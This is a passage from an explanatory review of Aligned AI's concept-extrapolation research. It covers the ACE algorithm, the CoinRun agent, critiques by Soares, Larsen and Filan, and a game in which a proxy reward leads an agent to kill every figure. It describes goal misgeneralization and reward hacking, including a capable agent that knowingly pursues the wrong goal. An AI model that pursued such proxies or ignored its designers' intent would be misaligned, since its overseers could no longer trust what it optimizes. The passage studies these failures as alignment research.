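Daniels and colleagues name sensitivity to the bound as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. To find a good bound without labels for the new data, they suggest training ACE many times with different bounds and keeping the highest one that does not cause a large rise in the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on the artificial image datasets and a moderate one on real photographs. But they chose the threshold for a "large" rise using the true mix rates and test scores, which a real user would not have.

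ACE has an advantage over DivDis and D-BAT when choosing settings. Under a complete spurious correlation, accuracy on the labelled data doesn't help with this choice, because a network that has learned only the shortcut gets a perfect score. ACE's loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data together tracked its accuracy on the test data almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of that relationship depended on the mix rate.

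The other limitation is that the two heads can disagree about something irrelevant. A HappyFaces network could satisfy the loss with one head that classifies by the word and another that does the same but changes its answer in dimly lit photographs. Both would fit the labelled data if it contained no dim photographs. The heads would then disagree confidently, though neither had learned to recognize a smile. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding techniques that make the network represent the labelled and unlabelled data more similarly, but leave this to future work. A person comparing examples from the two heads might notice the problem, but couldn't fix it by choosing a head because neither would be correct.

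### What remains unknown about the CoinRun agent

The 2025 paper describes ACE as a class of algorithms and tests one member, which selects the top k examples. Its experiments, including those in the appendices, involve only classifiers and no reinforcement learning, and its references do not include the 2023 CoinRun paper. Readers therefore cannot use the 2025 paper to confirm which algorithm produced the CoinRun agent's rewards.

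The two versions of ACE are probably related. Armstrong, Maranhão and Gorman worked on both papers, and both versions use unlabelled data to produce two candidates. A reward function in CoinRun can also be treated as a classifier that sorts moments of the game into rewarded and unrewarded.

But the 2025 settings would not transfer directly. The CoinRun agent saved at most 2,500 moments from 50 test levels, and each level has one coin. If a candidate reward marks only the moment of success, at most 50 of them (2%) could show the agent getting a coin away from the right-hand wall. Even the lower bound in the 2025 experiments, 0.1, would require 5% from each disagreement group if split equally. The 2023 team must have used a much smaller lower bound, selected or weighted the images, or used a different loss. The 2022 "extrapolate" variant for low mix rates suggests that the company had worked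 on this problem, but it never published that method under that name.

Anyone who tried to repeat the CoinRun result from the 2025 paper would have to make these choices again. A successful attempt would show that this kind of algorithm can find the coin, but a failed one would be harder to interpret because the original agent might have used a different version of ACE.

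## How outsiders judged the result and what has been tried since

The most detailed outside criticism of Aligned AI came in the summer of 2022, a year before the CoinRun result. It concerned the company's plan, and the experiment addresses only some of the objections.

### Getting the right goal into the agent

Larsen gave a short opinion of the plan in his and Lifland's overview of alignment research. He liked its focus on distribution shift, which he saw as one of the fundamental hard parts of alignment, but he did not see how to combine the plan with deep learning. Some AI systems explicitly search for the actions that score best under a stated goal, and designers can change the system's goal by rewriting it. A network trained end to end has no stated goal to rewrite. Training rewards its behaviour, and the goal it ends up with is a by-product. Larsen concluded that even if designers worked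 out the right extrapolation of human goals, they would still not know how to train a deep learning system to pursue it.

The CoinRun result is some evidence that an inferred reward can redirect a deep network. After further training on the reward that ACE had inferred, the agent collected more coins, and in one filmed level it turned back for a coin it had passed. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was no control for the extra training.

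Larsen's deeper worry, that the agent may have learned another proxy, remains unresolved. The inferred reward separates the coin from the right-hand wall, but such a proxy could have coincided with that reward on the levels the agent practised on. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which shows how easily this can happen. Armstrong and colleagues evaluated their agent on the same kind of level it had practised on, so their test would not reveal such a proxy.

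Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related doubt in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He was worried about a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He understood Aligned AI to be teaching image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous pictures. He thought this was worth doing and useful for clarifying the goal of an AI that people could already aim at goals, but he did not see how it would help anyone aim an AI in the first place. He wrote that some version of concept extrapolation might help with the core problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, which he considered high praise.

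Soares also reproduced a reply by Rob Bensinger, who expected little overlap between making a classifier cautious and making a very powerful AI safe. Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He feared that calling the first problem "alignment" would create a false sense of progress on the second.

Armstrong answered that the company wanted an AI's reward function to update at the same time as its model of the world. Gorman agreed that aligning a very powerful AI would take more than scaling up the work of making today's systems robust. But she argued that researchers needed a version of the problem small enough to study now, and hoped that some of the methods would carry over.

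CoinRun moved the work from classifiers to an agent that acts, as Armstrong had told Soares it would. But the update happened in steps rather than simultaneously: the agent explored, ACE produced two candidates, a person picked one, and the agent retrained. That sequence is safe only if the agent can do little harm in the meantime, as in a video game. The agent also became no more capable before its goal came into question; only its surroundings changed. Armstrong treats both kinds of change as changes in the world model, but Soares was worried specifically about a sudden gain in capability.

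### Goals that flip at an arbitrary point

Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on a different problem in their AXRP interview. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a state that no AI has seen before. If an AI has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance, its evidence fits equally well with him wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Filan asked how a method of extrapolation could rule out the second goal.

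Armstrong mainly answered that a real reversal should show signs beforehand. Somebody who planned to turn against Bitcoin would probably have said so, or made plans to cash out. Without such signs, Armstrong would ignore the possibility, just as people ignore the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue next year. He added that simpler goals deserve more weight, although he did not want to rely too heavily on this. People's values also rarely reverse for no reason, and most people would say they don't want theirs to.

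When Filan asked how to code this, Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate goal on several criteria, including simplicity, an absence of random reversals and agreement with people's preferences about their own preferences. The AI would look for the goal with the best combined score. A programmer could add the rule against reversals by hand, which Armstrong thought was fine because designers already build value judgements into software, for instance by treating numbered lists as a sign of clickbait.

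Armstrong also proposed averaging over the candidates, arguing that odd possibilities would tend to cancel out. Filan objected that if one candidate values human happiness at +1 and another values it at −1, the average is zero and the AI stops caring about anything. Armstrong replied that other odd candidates would depart in the opposite direction, such as by valuing happiness twice as much.

Whether this works depends on the weights. If the unchanged goal has a weight of 0.8 and the flipped and doubled versions have 0.1 each, the average is

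0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9,

and the AI behaves almost normally. With weights of 0.5 on the unchanged goal and 0.5 on the flipped one, Filan's zero comes back. The weights have to come from somewhere other than the evidence, and Armstrong said as much when he compared the problem to the problem of induction in science. This is a fair defence, because every method of learning from examples needs some such preference. But it means that the quality of an extrapolation depends largely on where that preference comes from.

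The goals that ACE proposes depend on the unlabelled data and on the features that the network finds easy to learn. The levels that the CoinRun agent explored led ACE to separate the coin from the wall, but nothing in them would have led it to propose a goal that flips with the length of a blockchain. ACE would also have missed an important distinction if it never came up in those levels. Filan gave the example of switching off everybody's consciousness, a change that matters enormously. Armstrong conceded that telling such a change from an irrelevant one draws on human judgement.

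### Comments on the announcement

Armstrong's announcement of the CoinRun result on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum drew little response. Three comments raised substantive questions, and he does not appear to have answered any of them there.

One asked simply, "So, what's ACE?" The 2025 paper answers this for classifiers but not for the CoinRun agent.

Another comment concerned an extra example in the announcement, in which the labelled pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar and frowning faces with a blue one. Armstrong reported that ACE had separated expression from colour, even though colour is a much simpler feature. The commenter asked how anyone could know that ACE had separated those two features. In an experiment, researchers can check by testing the two classifiers on frowning faces with red bars and smiling faces with blue ones, because they know the right answer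 for both features. A user in the field would have only the examples on which the classifiers disagree. Armstrong had already acknowledged this difficulty in his exchange with Soares. He thought that a picture of a smiling face marked "SAD" gives people direct insight into the goals an algorithm is comparing, but accepted that they still wouldn't know which features it was really using.

The same commenter saw a resemblance to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI both try to maximize the person's reward but only the person knows what it is, and asked how ACE avoids the problems of that approach. ACE has no special advantage on one of them, which is getting a deep learning system to try to maximize the person's reward at all. Larsen considered this the hard part of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and his objection to Aligned AI was very similar.

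The third comment questioned whether anybody needs a method like ACE. Its writer argued that AI becomes extremely dangerous only once it can do scientific research reliably, because that would let it improve itself. Research requires noticing when a model has broken down, considering several hypotheses and finding experiments to decide between them. An AI that could do this would see a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, realize that its past rewards fit two goals, and try each one or ask a person. The writer thought an AI without these abilities would be less of a threat, unless it was superhumanly persuasive or somebody gave it control of weapons.

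Trying each goal would not work in this test, because the new levels give no rewards, but the agent could still ask a person. The bigger problem is that an agent able to find out what its designers meant may not want to. A highly intelligent agent whose goal was to reach the right-hand wall might understand that its designers had meant the coin and still go to the wall.

The commenter linked to a longer version of the argument. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* deals with this gap by assuming that the AI is a "value learner", one already trying to discover what people want and to act on it. Research into human preferences is useful to such an AI whatever else it is doing, and it has good reason to be cautious wherever its model of those preferences might not apply. For a research-capable AI with a fixed goal written by humans, the essay predicts doom.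 It also doubts that a deep neural network trained by current methods could do all the necessary reasoning by itself. The argument therefore gives a reason to build agents that treat their goals as uncertain, as Aligned AI is trying to do, but it does not show that capable agents will turn out that way without help.

### Surveys and replications

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the CoinRun experiment, or a detailed assessment of its numbers.

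Gavin Leech's survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) lists the CoinRun paper among the year's work on keeping goals stable in new situations. In a separate entry on Armstrong's research, Leech estimates that about four people were working on it, credits it with having "solved a toy problem" and lists a critique by Soares that predates the experiment. "Solved a toy problem" is a reasonable short label, but the survey is mostly an index of links and does not examine the evidence.

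The following year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, has only one entry in its section on goal robustness, about AIs that settle for a good enough outcome instead of maximizing. Armstrong's work is absent from that section, which could equally be due to a lack of new papers or a low opinion of the work.

### Asking an expert

Trinh and colleagues used CoinRun to study a different remedy, letting a weaker agent hand control to an expert during play. They compared rules for deciding when it should do so. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But with rules based on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to call the expert only after making a mistake, and the researchers found signs that the weaker agent did not represent the coin internally at all.

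If a trained agent has no internal representation of the coin, its designers cannot correct its goal just by adjusting the representations it already has. ACE avoids this problem because it learns its candidate rewards from images of the new levels.

The two sets of scores are not comparable because the expert had learned from the true reward on randomized levels and could take over in the middle of a game, while the ACE agent received a single answer from a human and then played alone. A high score in the experiment with the expert shows that an agent can use a competent helper well, but ACE is meant for cases where no such helper exists yet.

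### A reward function that corrects itself

Armstrong has since tried a simpler approach in Humans, a small game of his own, and has published the code. Figures enter from the left of the screen, and the player saves them by getting them off the right side. One key makes the leading figure drill through an obstacle. The other makes it explode, which clears some blocks but kills it and any figures nearby, and brings up a large frowning face to show disapproval. A yellow bar at the top grows whenever a figure escapes.

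The AI first learned a reward function from recordings of a person playing well. It learned to recognize a growing yellow bar, which was easier than recognizing an escape. But the frowning face was also yellow and covered the bar, so the face scored even higher than a rescue. An agent trained on this proxy reward blew up all the figures.

To detect the error, Armstrong collected the moments that scored highly under the proxy and those that had earned rewards in the recordings. He trained a classifier to tell them apart, using about 400 images in each group. It separated them almost at once, faster than it could tell one set of levels from another. The quick separation was a warning sign but not proof, because an agent might also produce unfamiliar scenes by finding a clever way to earn more of the true reward.

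The AI then learned a second reward function from the same recordings, with the suspicious high-scoring moments added as examples of low reward. An agent trained on the corrected version drilled constantly, which is nearly the best strategy. Its high-scoring moments were also hard to distinguish from those in the recordings, a sign that the correction had worked. Unlike in CoinRun, no person had to choose between the two rewards.

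Armstrong also tested ways of hedging between them. An agent that maximized whichever of the two rewards was lower did almost as well as possible. Weighting them equally gave middling and unstable results, and giving the proxy twice the weight was disastrous. This suggests that averaging the rewards, as the prudent CoinRun agent does, is a risky way to hedge. But maximizing the lower reward would not carry over directly to CoinRun. In Humans, a rescue satisfies both rewards, because the bar grows too. When the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level, getting it satisfies one reward and reaching the wall satisfies the other, so the lower of the two would be close to zero at any given moment.

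A reader who reran the code found a more basic weakness. The reader measured how strongly each reward function responded to artificial images in which the bar grew without a rescue, and to others in which a figure escaped while the bar stayed still. The response to the bar alone was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it, while the response to a rescue without the bar stayed near zero. The corrected function no longer rewarded explosions, but it still rewarded the bar's growth instead of the rescue, so an agent might still earn reward by making the bar grow in some other way.

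According to the reader, the bar grows with every rescue in the game, so no number of bad examples from play could teach the AI that rescues matter by themselves. Adding as few as 40 edited images of rescues with a motionless bar, labelled as good, worked much better. The response to rescues rose above zero, and the response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191. But whoever makes those images must already know that the bar is the wrong feature.
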